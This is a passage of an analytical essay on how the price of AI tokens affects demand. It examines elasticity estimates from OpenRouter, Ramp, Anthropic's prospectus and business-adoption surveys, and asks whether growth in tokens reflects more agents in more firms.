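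Some sellers of a model are also faster or more reliable than others, so the estimate in the last row includes a separate constant for each seller of each model. Suppose two sellers charge $1 per million tokens for a model and one cuts its price to 90 cents. With an elasticity of 1.11, its sales would rise by about 12 per cent relative to the other's.

The standard error is 0.22, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5. Demirer and colleagues also warn that they can't fully remove the effect of demand on prices. For example, if a host raises its price when its chips are busy, high prices will coincide with high sales, and customers will look less sensitive to price than they are.

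### Why one seller's elasticity is not the market's

A seller that cuts its price can sell more tokens by taking sales from rivals or by attracting work that customers would not otherwise have given to AI. Only the new work raises total use. Suppose ten hosts each sell 100 billion tokens a day, and one of them cuts its price by 10 per cent and sells 112 billion. If all the extra tokens come from the other nine, the seller's elasticity is about 1.1 and the market's is zero.

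In a standard model of competing sellers, the two are related as follows:

elasticity for one seller = w × (1 − x) + e × x

Here x is the seller's share of the market, w measures how readily customers switch between sellers, and e is the elasticity for the whole market. If w is 3, e is 0.5 and the seller has a tenth of the market, the elasticity of demand for its product is 2.75. But if every seller cuts its price by the same percentage, customers have no new reason to switch, and the elasticity of total use is 0.5.

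The estimate of 1.11 measures only w. If every host of a model cut its price by a tenth on the same day and use of the model doubled, the fixed effect for that model on that day would absorb the doubling, and the estimate would not change.

Demirer and colleagues reason that e must be well below w, because customers switch between sellers more readily than they find new work for AI. Since w is barely above 1, they reject a Jevons effect in the short run.

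The premise is reasonable, but 1.1 is surprisingly low for hosts that sell the same model. If customers compared prices every day, a host that charged 10 per cent more than its rivals would lose most of its business. Many customers must stay with a more expensive host because of its reliability or data policy, or because nobody checks the prices. If inertia keeps w low, e could be higher than w.

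Automatic routing may push the estimate the other way. OpenRouter's customers can name a host or let its software choose one, partly on price. Suppose software chooses the host for 40 per cent of tokens and responds to price with an elasticity of 2, while customers who choose for themselves respond with an elasticity of 0.5. The average elasticity is then 1.1, more than twice that of the customers who choose for themselves. Routing also only moves tokens between hosts, without leading anyone to use more of them.

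Demirer and colleagues do not settle how demand responds to price in the long run. Firms may take a long time to decide whether to use AI and for what, so a price change that has little effect this month could still contribute to large growth over several years.

They also found that Claude 4 Sonnet, which cost the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took most of its early traffic from that model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but less capable than the best models of early 2025, seemed to add to total use without taking much from other models. So did xAI's cheap coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, which gained a large share of OpenRouter's tokens within a week of its release in August 2025.

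This pattern suggests that cheap models bring in new work, as the threshold argument predicts. But the evidence is weak because the usage charts cover only the 20 days before and after each launch and have no comparison group. Customers might have been buying the same tokens elsewhere. Grok Code Fast 1 was also free in one popular coding app, and free tokens don't raise spending.

### How an assumed market size changes the answer

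*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), an honours thesis at New York University, estimated demand across 53 models from 11 companies over the 27 weeks to February 2026. Prices of individual models hardly moved in that time. Changes over time accounted for 0.02 per cent of the variation in prices, and differences between models accounted for the rest.

Lisk therefore combined each company's models into groups (flagship, balanced and value) and followed the average price of each group. That raised the share of variation over time to 23 per cent. But a group's average price also falls when customers move to a cheaper model within it, even if no seller has changed a price. To reduce this problem, Lisk used only the part of each price that the number and quality of competing products could predict.

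The method also needs a figure for the size of the whole market, including tokens that customers buy elsewhere and work they might have used AI for but didn't. Nobody knows this figure, so Lisk assumed it was twice OpenRouter's token count, which gave an average elasticity of 0.78, and then tried other values.

| Assumed market size, as a multiple of OpenRouter's tokens | Elasticity for one group of models | Implied elasticity if every price on OpenRouter fell |
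|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 2.5 | 1.21 | 0.07 |

As the assumed market grows, the elasticity for one group falls from above 1 to below it, then rises above it again. When the market is assumed to be three times OpenRouter's tokens, the model breaks down and a higher price appears to raise sales. Whether the estimate exceeds the threshold for the Jevons paradox therefore depends on an assumption that nobody can check, so Lisk treats the exact level of price sensitivity as suggestive.

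The last column follows from Lisk's equations. When every price on OpenRouter falls by the same percentage, customers have no reason to switch between its models, so the platform gains tokens only from outside. Its elasticity is the equation's price coefficient multiplied by the share of the market outside OpenRouter, or 0.211 × 0.5 in the middle row. On this calculation, an elasticity of 0.78 for one group of models corresponds to an elasticity of only about 0.1 for the whole platform.

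That striking gap is not a measurement. Lisk defined the market as a fixed multiple of OpenRouter's weekly tokens, so when those tokens tripled during the period, the assumed market tripled too. OpenRouter's share therefore stayed constant, so the data could not show whether falling prices had brought in new work.

Lisk's evidence is stronger on where customers go when a price changes. When one group of models becomes more expensive, demand shifts about 15 times as strongly to models of the same kind (open or proprietary) as to models of the other kind. This result barely changes when the assumed market size is 1.5 instead of 2. A price war among open-weight models would therefore mostly move customers from one open-weight model to another.

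### What happens after a seller changes its price

The newest estimates come from the December 2026 version of *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, which uses OpenRouter data from 2024 to 2026. It compares models with similar benchmark scores, speed and other features, and estimates an elasticity of about 0.7 for a single model.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu tried to estimate the causal effect of price from DeepSeek's release of very cheap models in January 2025. If that release changed what customers were willing to pay, expensive models should have lost more share than cheap ones in the following weeks. The method again gave about 0.7, but it gave much the same result in other eight-week periods, when nothing comparable had happened. When they compared each model only with itself over time, the estimate was too imprecise to use. The 0.7 figure therefore reflects the ordinary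 difference in sales between expensive and cheap models and is weak evidence of the effect of DeepSeek's prices.

The study also followed closed models whose own list price changed by at least 10 per cent, which happened only 23 times. The estimated elasticity was 0.06 one week after the change, 0.63 after eight weeks and 0.89 after twelve. Customers need time to test a different model and adapt their software to it. Using a separate estimate of how quickly customers switch models, the study puts the full response at 0.87, with a plausible range of 0.36 to 1.49. The models' shares were already rising in the month before a price cut, so this figure is only indicative.

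Profit margins suggest a higher elasticity. A seller whose elasticity is below 1 can raise its price, take in more money and spend less on computing, so a company that maximises profit should never set a price at which its elasticity is below 1. In the standard theory, its margin as a share of the price equals 1 divided by its elasticity. The study estimates a typical margin of 73 per cent from the gap between what developers charge for open-weight models and what the cheapest host charges. This implies an elasticity of about 1.4, or 1.9 if the company allows for customers switching among its own models.

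Lisk suggests that the lower estimates could still be right because AI companies may be charging less than the most profitable price to win customers who will find it hard to leave later. In that case, the rule about margins overstates how strongly customers respond.

All these figures describe a model's share of OpenRouter's tokens. Like Demirer and colleagues' last estimate, they leave out growth common to all models, so they can't show whether a general fall in prices raises total use. Zhang, Zhang and Xu did test one possible source of growth, the number of tokens in each request. A lower price went with slightly longer or slightly shorter requests, depending on the method.

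### OpenRouter's summer discounts

From 27 July to 14 August 2026, customers could buy OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra through OpenRouter at half price. On 30 July, OpenAI also cut its list prices by 80 per cent for Luna and 20 per cent for Terra. From then until the sale ended, Luna cost 90 per cent less than it had originally and Terra 60 per cent less. Sol stayed at its list price.

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily tokens during the sale with the average for the 19 days before it. The table adds rough estimates of spending changes and elasticities, based on 30 July prices.

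| Model | Price as a share of the original | Tokens | Spending | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10% | 13.8 times as many | 1.4 times the old level | 1.1 |
| Terra | 40% | 5.6 times as many | 2.2 times the old level | 1.9 |
| Sol | 100% | 1.1 times as many | 1.1 times the old level | – |

The elasticity is the logarithm of the rise in tokens divided by the logarithm of the fall in price. For Luna that is log 13.8 ÷ log 10, or about 1.1. This is slightly too low because Luna's price was cut by only half for the first three days. Adjusting for the 11 per cent growth in Sol's tokens barely changes either estimate.

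Taken at face value, these numbers support the Jevons argument, since customers spent more on both models after large price cuts. Token use also grew more than the study of list prices would predict. At that study's elasticity of 0.87, Luna's tokens would have risen about 7 times and Terra's about 2.2 times.

But the models were new. OpenRouter's customers first got access to them on 9 July, a day after the comparison period began, so that period includes a day when they were unavailable and the first days of testing. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that a leading model's share within an app usually peaks about four weeks after its arrival. Luna and Terra would have reached that point during the sale, so some of their growth would probably have happened without it.

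Sol launched on the same day and grew by only 11 per cent, which suggests that this effect was small. The comparison is imperfect, though. Developers may try a company's best model at once but take longer to move routine work to its cheaper ones. Some may also have left Sol for Terra during the sale, and OpenAI made Sol faster on the day it cut the other two models' prices.

#### New work or rivals' customers

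Luna and Terra's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent. Other companies' models lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from rivals. A seller can have a high elasticity this way even if total use doesn't change.

However, a fall in rivals' share doesn't prove that their customers left. Suppose rivals sell 93 tokens for every 7 that OpenAI sells. If OpenAI then sells 13 and rivals still sell 93, the rivals' share falls from 93 to about 88 per cent. The actual change in shares was close to this, and OpenRouter reports that use of other companies' models rose gently during the sale.

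The discounts may therefore have brought in some new work. But OpenRouter was expanding very fast in 2026, so they may also have kept rivals from growing as much as they otherwise would have. Some of the work that was new to OpenRouter may also have come from OpenAI's direct customers, who had a good reason to switch because Luna and Terra cost half as much through OpenRouter during the sale as at OpenAI's own list prices.

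#### After the sale ended

When the sale ended on 14 August, the price of Luna and Terra doubled, but it stayed below July's level because OpenAI's list-price cuts remained. Over the next six days, customers used 38 per cent more tokens a day on the two models than during the sale. The same arithmetic as before would imply that doubling the price raised demand, which makes no sense. Something other than price must have been pushing use up strongly, and it may have been doing so during the sale as well.

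OpenRouter attributes the rise mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. More than 100,000 customers used Luna or Terra during the sale, but only 32 per cent of them used either model in the following six days, and only 18 per cent matched or exceeded their earlier pace. Most customers cut back or stopped, as one would expect when a price doubles, but a handful of large accounts increased their use by more than enough to make up for it.

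The lasting cuts also make the response hard to interpret. A company that expects a price to return to normal in three weeks may use the discount to finish a backlog or test a model, while one that expects Luna to stay 80 per cent cheaper has reason to build a product around it. Customers faced both kinds of price cut at once, so the daily totals combine their responses to the two.

Sol's own half-price sale began on 17 August, and its use jumped immediately. Developers had been able to test Sol for more than a month by then, so novelty probably explains less of this jump. The jump shows that a discount can quickly draw tokens to a model, but the same question remains about where those tokens came from.

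### An experiment on every price at once

According to Demirer and colleagues, the ideal experiment for measuring how far new models replace old ones would give a random group of users access to a new model and compare them with users without it. To measure the market-wide response to price, researchers would need to randomise the price of every model.

Researchers could recruit several thousand firms and offer half of them, chosen at random, a 50 per cent refund on all their token bills. The refund should apply whichever company sells the tokens, so that firms gain nothing by switching sellers. Both groups would have the same new models and news, so a lasting difference in their token use would reflect the price. The elasticity would be above 1 only if the firms with refunds used more than twice as many tokens as the others.

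The refund would have to last at least a year, and the firms would have to know that from the start. The response to list-price changes was still growing after twelve weeks, and a firm needs longer than that to build a new product or reorganise a department. Offering different groups refunds of 25, 50, 75 and 90 per cent would also show whether demand jumps once a large class of work becomes affordable.

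Very large customers would make the results noisy, as they did after OpenRouter's sale. Researchers could reduce this noise by sorting firms by past spending and choosing at random within each size group. The experiment would also be expensive. If 1,000 firms that normally spend $5,000 a month doubled their use at half price, their bills before the refund would come to $10 million a month, and the researchers would have to pay back half of that, or $60 million over a year.

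Even then, the result could be too high. A contract-review company with a refund could lower its prices and win customers from a competitor without one. It would buy more tokens and the competitor fewer, while the total amount of contract review stayed the same. If tokens became cheaper for everyone, neither company would gain this advantage. Giving the refund to every firm in some industries or countries and to none in others would largely avoid the problem, but would leave far fewer groups to compare.

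A token tax could provide a rough version of this test. If one country taxed tokens and a similar neighbour did not, researchers could compare how token use changed in each. The comparison would show how firms respond to a price rise, but they may respond differently to a cut. For example, a firm that has already rebuilt its work around agents may keep them when tokens become more expensive.

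## What total usage and spending showed in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has run an experiment of that kind, so most of the public argument about AI demand relies on customers' total token use and spending, and how both changed as prices fell. These totals come from companies that each see only part of the market. In most of the totals, spending grew enormously during 2025 and the first half of 2026 and then almost stopped growing, while token use kept climbing.

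### Token counts

By Dubach's count, Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, a 330-fold increase. Usage grew about 49-fold in the first year and 6.7-fold in the second. These figures cover all of Google's products, including those people use for free, so they are a poor guide to what customers would pay for.

OpenRouter handles fewer tokens than Google, but its traffic is growing faster. It rose 46-fold, from 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of 1 December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). At that weekly volume, OpenRouter would handle about 1.1 quadrillion tokens a month, a third of Google's total in May. Some tokens could appear in both counts, because OpenRouter sells access to Google's models.

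### Spending on OpenRouter

EconoTimes compares paid use on OpenRouter in the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026. Customers bought 44 times as many tokens in the second week and spent 7.6 times as much, so the average price per token fell by 83 per cent.

OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity, which compares growth in use with the fall in price, dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth. In the latest four weeks, token use rose 39 per cent on the previous four and spending growth rounded to zero, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1.

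The total leaves out subscriptions, purchases made directly from AI companies, free models, OpenRouter's internal accounts, reseller traffic and customers who use their own API keys. Leaving out those customers could hide growth. If a company becomes big enough to negotiate its own contract with Anthropic and starts using its own key, its spending drops out of the total, even if that spending has doubled.

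Much of the fall in the average price came from customers changing models. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, found that Chinese open-weight models had grown since March from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage to more than half. Asplund also reports that token volume nearly tripled while OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60 per cent, which would raise its revenue by only a fifth. The article also includes a growth rate of 29 per cent a month over four months, which would nearly triple revenue, so the figures can't all describe the same months.

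The shift continued into the autumn. *LLM支出指数周降7% 成本拐点显现 AI算力需求持续攀升* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that OpenRouter's token use rose 3 per cent in one week around the start of November, to 193.6 trillion. Use of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, jumped 43 per cent that week and reached a quarter of the total. If the DeepSeek percentages refer to tokens, combined use of the other models fell by almost 6 per cent. One week is limited evidence, but some customers seem to have been moving existing work to a cheaper model.

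### Spending by businesses on Ramp

Ramp's data come from payments by American businesses that use its spending platform, more than 85,000 according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026) reports that their average monthly spending on tokens grew 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. Some companies found that they had moved too fast. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and its president, Andrew Macdonald, then said it was hard to connect rising spending on Claude with more value for customers.

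Spending growth had nearly stopped by the autumn. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that total AI spending rose 1.65 per cent in October, to a new peak. Token spending grew 2.1 per cent at OpenAI and 0.5 per cent at Anthropic. The average price per million tokens fell 21 per cent over the latest month. If the price and spending figures cover the same weeks, businesses must have bought about 28 per cent more tokens.

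The October figures don't support Kharazian's remark to Phillips that the heaviest users were slowing their spending fastest. The top 1 per cent of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month, up 9 per cent from September. The top 10 per cent spent $801, about the same as before, and the median firm spent $16.32.

The remark fits August better, when spending by the top 1 per cent fell from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee. But Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) notes that late transactions had already raised its July figure from about $7,400 to $8,000. If August's figure later rose by the same proportion, the fall would shrink from 9.7 per cent to less than 3 per cent. Many engineers also take holidays in August, which may have reduced spending. The top 1 per cent is only about 850 of 85,000 businesses, and Ramp cautions that its estimates for such a small group are volatile.

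In Ramp's newest data, engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp could classify by department in October, though they spent less than at their summer peak. The share from customer service and support rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October. A few large companies could account for a rise that fast. Kharazian expects support teams to rely on cheap, fast models, so their work may add far more to token counts than to revenue.

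Ramp's panel misses many of the largest contracts because, as Tunguz points out, corporate card data leave out direct enterprise deals and cloud marketplaces, which bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. As on OpenRouter, a heavy user that signs a contract elsewhere can look as if it has cut its spending.

Measured spending growth depends heavily on which customers are counted. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) puts it at 40 per cent in October, when Ramp's businesses increased their spending by less than 2 per cent. In the same EconoTimes data, spending growth fell to 8 per cent in November, although token use rose by 79 per cent.

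### A price index mistaken for a spending total

Slok claimed that spending on large language models had doubled, and Fortune repeated the claim. Slok treated Silicon Data's Token Expenditure Index as total spending, but it is a price. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* defines it as a blended rate in dollars per million tokens.

So the doubling means that customers were paying about twice as much for an average token, probably because they had moved to more expensive models. Slok concluded nearly the opposite. The price of any given model may still have been falling, and the index doesn't measure how many tokens customers bought.

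By early November the index had fallen to 89 cents, less than half its late-May peak. If Slok had read the index correctly, total spending would have more than halved during a period when spending by Ramp's businesses reached a new peak. Slok was probably still right that bills were rising in the first half of 2026, since OpenRouter, Ramp and Anthropic all recorded large increases.

### Anthropic's revenue

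Anthropic's prospectus covers all of one company's sales, including the contracts that Ramp misses. Revenue grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, which implies about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025. If existing customers spent nine times as much as before throughout the period, they account for about two-thirds of the 2026 figure and new customers for the rest. The total includes subscriptions as well as token sales.

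The prospectus contains one of the few cases in which revenue changed soon after a price cut. After Anthropic launched the cheaper Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its quarterly sales growth rose from 48 to 132 per cent, and Tunguz concludes that the price elasticity of demand is well above 1.

If sales would otherwise have grown by 48 per cent again, they ended up 57 per cent higher than they would have been. In the Artificial Analysis tests described earlier, the cost of the same work fell by a little under half. If all of Anthropic's customers had saved that much, and if the saving explained all the extra sales, the elasticity would be about 1.7.

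But Opus 4.5 was also a better model. If its quality alone would have raised sales by 30 per cent at the old price, the elasticity falls to about 1.3. If quality would have raised them by 57 per cent, the elasticity falls to exactly 1. Better models could easily have had an effect that large, since OpenRouter dates the takeoff of autonomous agents to early 2026, just after the launch. Anthropic may also have taken customers from its rivals, which would raise its own revenue without raising total spending on AI.

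Growth then slowed. Anthropic amended its prospectus in early November to add the third quarter, and SaaStr reports that its "dollar growth" had stalled. Revenue can still rise when dollar growth stalls, but by no more each quarter than in the one before. Ramp's data show that businesses raised their token spending at Anthropic by only 0.5 per cent in October, which suggests a sharper slowdown, at least among customers who pay by the token.

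### Checking the published ratios

Tunguz divides the growth in tokens by the fall in price and reports that a 1 per cent price drop brings 4.3 per cent more tokens on Ramp and 6.8 per cent more on OpenRouter. The arithmetic has a problem, and there is also a question of what such a ratio means.

Ramp customers bought 11.1 times as many tokens for 4.7 times as much money, so the average price must have fallen by 58 per cent, but Tunguz gives 43 per cent. Calculated with logarithms, as for the summer discounts, the ratio of usage growth to price decline is 2.8 with a 58 per cent fall and 4.3 with Tunguz's figure.

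Tunguz gives no dates for these two multiples, so the price might come from a different period. But a chart that runs from January 2025 to November 2026 has the same mismatch. It shows 85 times as many tokens for 29 times as much spending, which implies that the price fell to 34 per cent of its starting level, but the chart puts it at 46 per cent. In both comparisons the implied price is about a quarter below the stated one, which suggests a common cause. The stated price could be an average that includes earlier, more expensive weeks.

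An outside tracker cited in the same article shows OpenRouter's tokens up 50-fold and spending up 21-fold. OpenRouter's own figures show increases of 44-fold and 7.6-fold. The periods may differ, and the tracker would overstate spending if it multiplied tokens by list prices, because it would miss the discounts on cached text.

The table recalculates each ratio from tokens and spending. For Ramp in October, the token count is an estimate based on spending and price.

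| Source and period | Tokens | Spending | Implied fall in price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, January 2025 to November 2026 | 85 times | 29 times | 66% | 4.1 |
| Ramp, undated | 11.1 times | 4.7 times | 58% | 2.8 |
| OpenRouter (outside tracker) | 50 times | 21 times | 58% | 4.5 |
| OpenRouter, January to November 2026 | 44 times | 7.6 times | 83% | 2.2 |
| Ramp, October 2026 | 1.28 times | 1.01 times | 21% | 1.0 |
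| EconoTimes, October to November 2026 | 1.79 times | 1.08 times | 40% | 1.2 |
| OpenRouter, latest four weeks | 1.39 times | unchanged | 28% | 1.0 |

The ratios for long periods lie between 2.2 and 4.5, and the ratios for the autumn are close to 1.

### Why the ratios are not elasticities

In the formula from the first section, Q = A × p⁻ᵉ, A stands for everything other than price that affects demand, and almost all of it changed between January and November 2026. If R is the number of times tokens multiplied, a is the number of times A multiplied, and c is the old price divided by the new one, then

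log R ÷ log c = e + log a ÷ log c

The left side is the published ratio, which is higher than the elasticity, e, whenever A grew while prices fell.

OpenRouter's own totals for January to November fit very different elasticities:

| If the elasticity was | Cheaper tokens alone multiplied use by | Other causes multiplied it by | Effect of the price fall alone on spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 18 | down by 58% |
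| 1 | 5.8 | 7.6 | none |
| 1.5 | 14 | 3.2 | 2.4 times as much |
| 2.2 | 44 | 1 | 7.6 times as much |

Every row gives 44 times as many tokens and 7.6 times as much spending. The published ratio, in the last row, is correct only if better models, new products and new customers added nothing to usage in almost a year. OpenRouter's data make that very unlikely. API keys that behave like agents accounted for 19 per cent of its tokens in December 2025 and 79 per cent in November 2026, and OpenRouter lists the arrival of autonomous agents first among the causes of its growth.

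The second-quarter figure of 5.5 is implausible as an elasticity because it would mean that halving the price multiplies token use by 45.

Customers also probably didn't become far less sensitive to price between the spring and the autumn. If the elasticity is 0.8 all year and other causes double demand every quarter, the ratio is 7.4 in a quarter when the price falls by 10 per cent and 1.6 in a quarter when it falls by 60 per cent. Customers respond in the same way both times, but the larger price cut accounts for more of the growth. The price war began in the third quarter, so OpenRouter's measure could have dropped from 5.5 to 1.6 for this reason alone.

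Customers' own choices also distort the ratio. The 20-call agent from the first section uses 300,000 tokens and costs about 8 cents when repeated input is cheap. If its owner lets it run for 40 calls, it uses a million tokens and costs about 20 cents. Most of the extra tokens are cached text, so the average price per token falls by 26 per cent and the ratio comes out at 3.9, even though no seller has changed a price.

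Switching models has the opposite effect. If a firm moves the same work to a model that costs a tenth as much, its token use stays the same and the average price drops by 90 per cent, so the ratio is zero. YipitData finds that the effects of caching, list-price cuts and cheaper models have varied widely between groups of customers, and a single ratio for a whole platform blends them all.

The autumn ratios are still informative because they are so close to 1. If better models and new customers were still adding to demand in October and November, the immediate response to cheaper tokens must have been weaker than the ratio, and so below 1. That agrees with most estimates from list prices and from competing sellers. The response could be larger later, since customers were still adjusting twelve weeks after a change in list price, and many of the 2026 cuts were only a few months old.

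In 2025, a16z noted that a new model had quickly ended every apparent plateau in demand. If a new model ends the current plateau too, spending will rise again, and so will the ratio. That would be evidence that better models increase spending. Showing that cheaper tokens do so would require a rise in spending on models that were already on sale when their prices fell.

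## Whether more tokens mean more agents in more firms

Totals of tokens and spending also leave open where the extra tokens went. It helps to split total tokens, T, into three factors:

T = F × U × L

F is the number of firms that use AI, U is the average number of uses per firm, and L is the number of tokens per use. AI spreads through the economy when F or U rises. If an agent makes 40 calls instead of 20 to do the same work, only L rises, but the total token count looks much the same as if AI had spread.

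### How many firms use AI

Surveys measure F. The largest is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces how its question has changed. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks in "producing goods or services". It then widened the question to "any of its business functions", so older figures aren't comparable with newer ones. In October 2026, after an executive order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and mentioned the old name in brackets.

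Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share of American employers using AI, as measured by the wider question, rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. The first two surveys with the new name gave 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, so the change of name seems to have made little difference.

Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The Ramp AI Index counts businesses on Ramp's platform that pay an AI company, so it misses free tools and AI features built into other software (FRED Blog, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026). In Europe, the newest figures come from Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) and from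 a European Commission poll described in The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

| Source | What counts as use | Date | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, in Kent Applied | Any business function, last two weeks | 19 October to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |
| Kharazian (Ramp AI Index) | A payment to an AI company | October 2026 | 56.8% |
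| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives report that the firm actively uses AI | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| Statistics Finland | AI technologies | Spring 2026 | 55% |
| European Commission, in The Brussels Times | AI or algorithmic management, in small and mid-sized firms | Published October 2026 | 42% |

Much of the gap comes from which firms are in each sample. Most American employers are very small, and the Census Bureau counts a café with three staff the same as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by researchers at the Bureau, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI last winter, or 32 per cent when firms were weighted by employment. Ramp's customers are also keener on technology than the average firm.

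These surveys suggest that new adopters can explain only part of the growth in tokens. The Census share rose 1.45-fold in a year, which would have raised total tokens by 45 per cent if the average firm's use had stayed the same. Google's API sales grew 4.6-fold in roughly the same period, so use per firm must have more than tripled if Google's customers are typical. On OpenRouter, where tokens grew 44-fold between January and November, new adopters could explain even less of the growth. They also tend to start with small experiments, which reduces their contribution further.

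Adoption sped up around the time of the price war. The Census share rose by 2.2 percentage points in the 24 weeks to early May 2026, by 2.3 points in the next 12 weeks, and by 2.8 points in the 10 weeks after that. But adoption first sped up before OpenAI cut its prices at the end of July, and companies released better models throughout the period.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20 to 23 per cent of businesses expected to be using AI six months later. By early November, 25 per cent were using it, at least two percentage points more than expected. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption in the first half of 2025 had matched firms' plans, so the higher adoption after the price cuts is consistent with a small effect of price.

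Ramp's index shows no clear acceleration. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* put adoption at 44.8 per cent in October 2025. It has since risen by 12 points, or about one a month, and it rose by one point in October 2026. (Ramp may have revised the older figure since publishing it.)

### Counting agents

None of these surveys counts agents separately. The Census Bureau's examples of AI include "virtual agents", which could mean a simple chatbot on a website. The evidence on agents comes mainly from companies that sell tokens or write about token sellers, and it measures tokens and money.

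OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) sorts API keys each month into agentic, human and mixed by how often they call tools, how many turns their conversations have and how quickly their requests follow each other. Agentic keys overtook human keys in weekly tokens on 6 February 2026 and used about seven times as many by the end of September. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that OpenAI's enterprise customers began spending more on agents than on ChatGPT in April.

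If agents use seven times as many tokens as chats in total, there would be fewer than seven agent sessions for each chat, because an agent session uses more tokens. If a single agent uses four times as many tokens as a chat, as Anthropic has reported, there would be 1.75 agent sessions for each chat. If most of the agents work in teams that use fifteen times as many tokens as a chat, there would be fewer than half as many team sessions as chats.

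Some of the growth in agents' tokens probably came from longer runs. In September, cached input made up just under 90 per cent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, up from about 60 per cent in January. The agent from the first section, which starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each step, shows what a longer run does to this share:

| Calls in a run | Total tokens | Share that repeats earlier text |
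|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28,000 | 64% |
| 20 | 300,000 | 89% |
| 40 | 1,000,000 | 94% |

If sellers cached all the repeated text, lengthening runs from 4 calls to 20 would account for the whole rise in the cached share, and tokens would rise elevenfold with no new agents. This overstates the effect of longer runs, because OpenRouter reports that sellers across the industry also got better at caching. Ramp uses cached tokens as a proxy for agentic use, and finds that the cached share of Google's tokens is less than half that of its rivals. But this proxy also rises when runs get longer or caching improves, even if the number of agents stays the same.

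According to Fortune, Bain's analysts also found that tokens per query had risen as agents took on more complex tasks, and that teams asked for more once they believed AI could do the work. A count of tokens per query doesn't distinguish between giving an agent a new kind of task, which raises U, and asking for a more thorough version of an old one, which raises only L.

Firms may also have agent software without relying on it. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports on an August VentureBeat survey. Of the 75 companies that had OpenAI's tools for building agents, 52 used them as their main platform. Of the 45 that had Anthropic's tools, 17 used those as their main platform. The sample is small, but it suggests that a seller's customer list can greatly overstate how many companies have built much on its platform.

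### The claim that the agents are missing

In late 2026, a claim spread that the expected AI agents had not appeared. It comes from *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026), a short note by the Ramp researchers Stevens and Kharazian. They reason that if agents worked around the clock without human direction, businesses' token use would be spread more evenly through the week than their other activity, and the weekend share would be rising. Instead, Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5 per cent share of card transactions. They conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

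Sunday's share of total use fell, but if total use grew fivefold over that period, Sunday use still more than tripled.

Suppose that always-on agents use the same number of tokens every day, so that a seventh (14.3 per cent) of their tokens fall on Sunday, and that the remaining work has a lower Sunday share of h per cent. If s per cent of all tokens fall on Sunday, the fraction that comes from always-on agents is (s − h) ÷ (14.3 − h).

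| Sunday share of supervised work (h) | Always-on share, late 2025 | Always-on share, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5%, the same as card transactions | 42% | none |
| 5% | 52% | 14% |
| 3% | 60% | 29% |

Every row implies that always-on agents produced a large part of all tokens in late 2025 and then lost most of their share. That is very hard to believe, because agent-like keys went from 19 to 79 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in almost the same period. Something else must have raised the Sunday figure in 2025. Perhaps many early users were start-up founders and enthusiasts who worked at weekends, and ordinary office staff have joined them since. If so, the trend mostly reflects who uses AI rather than how independently agents work.

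The current level is better evidence. Even if nobody did supervised work on Sundays, always-on agents could account for at most 44 per cent of tokens (6.3 divided by 14.3). Stevens and Kharazian are therefore right that their data show no "software factories" of the kind some technology companies describe, at least none large enough to dominate the total. The sample may leave some out, because the largest users often buy under direct contracts that Ramp doesn't see.

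But when Kharazian (2026) sent the note to newsletter subscribers, one objected that customers write to support desks mostly on weekdays. An agent that answered every message without supervision would still use most of its tokens from Monday to Friday. Another reader said AT&T has nearly 500 agent workflows in production, all of which began under human oversight and gain independence only once they are accurate enough. In that case, the number of agents can grow quickly while their autonomy grows slowly.

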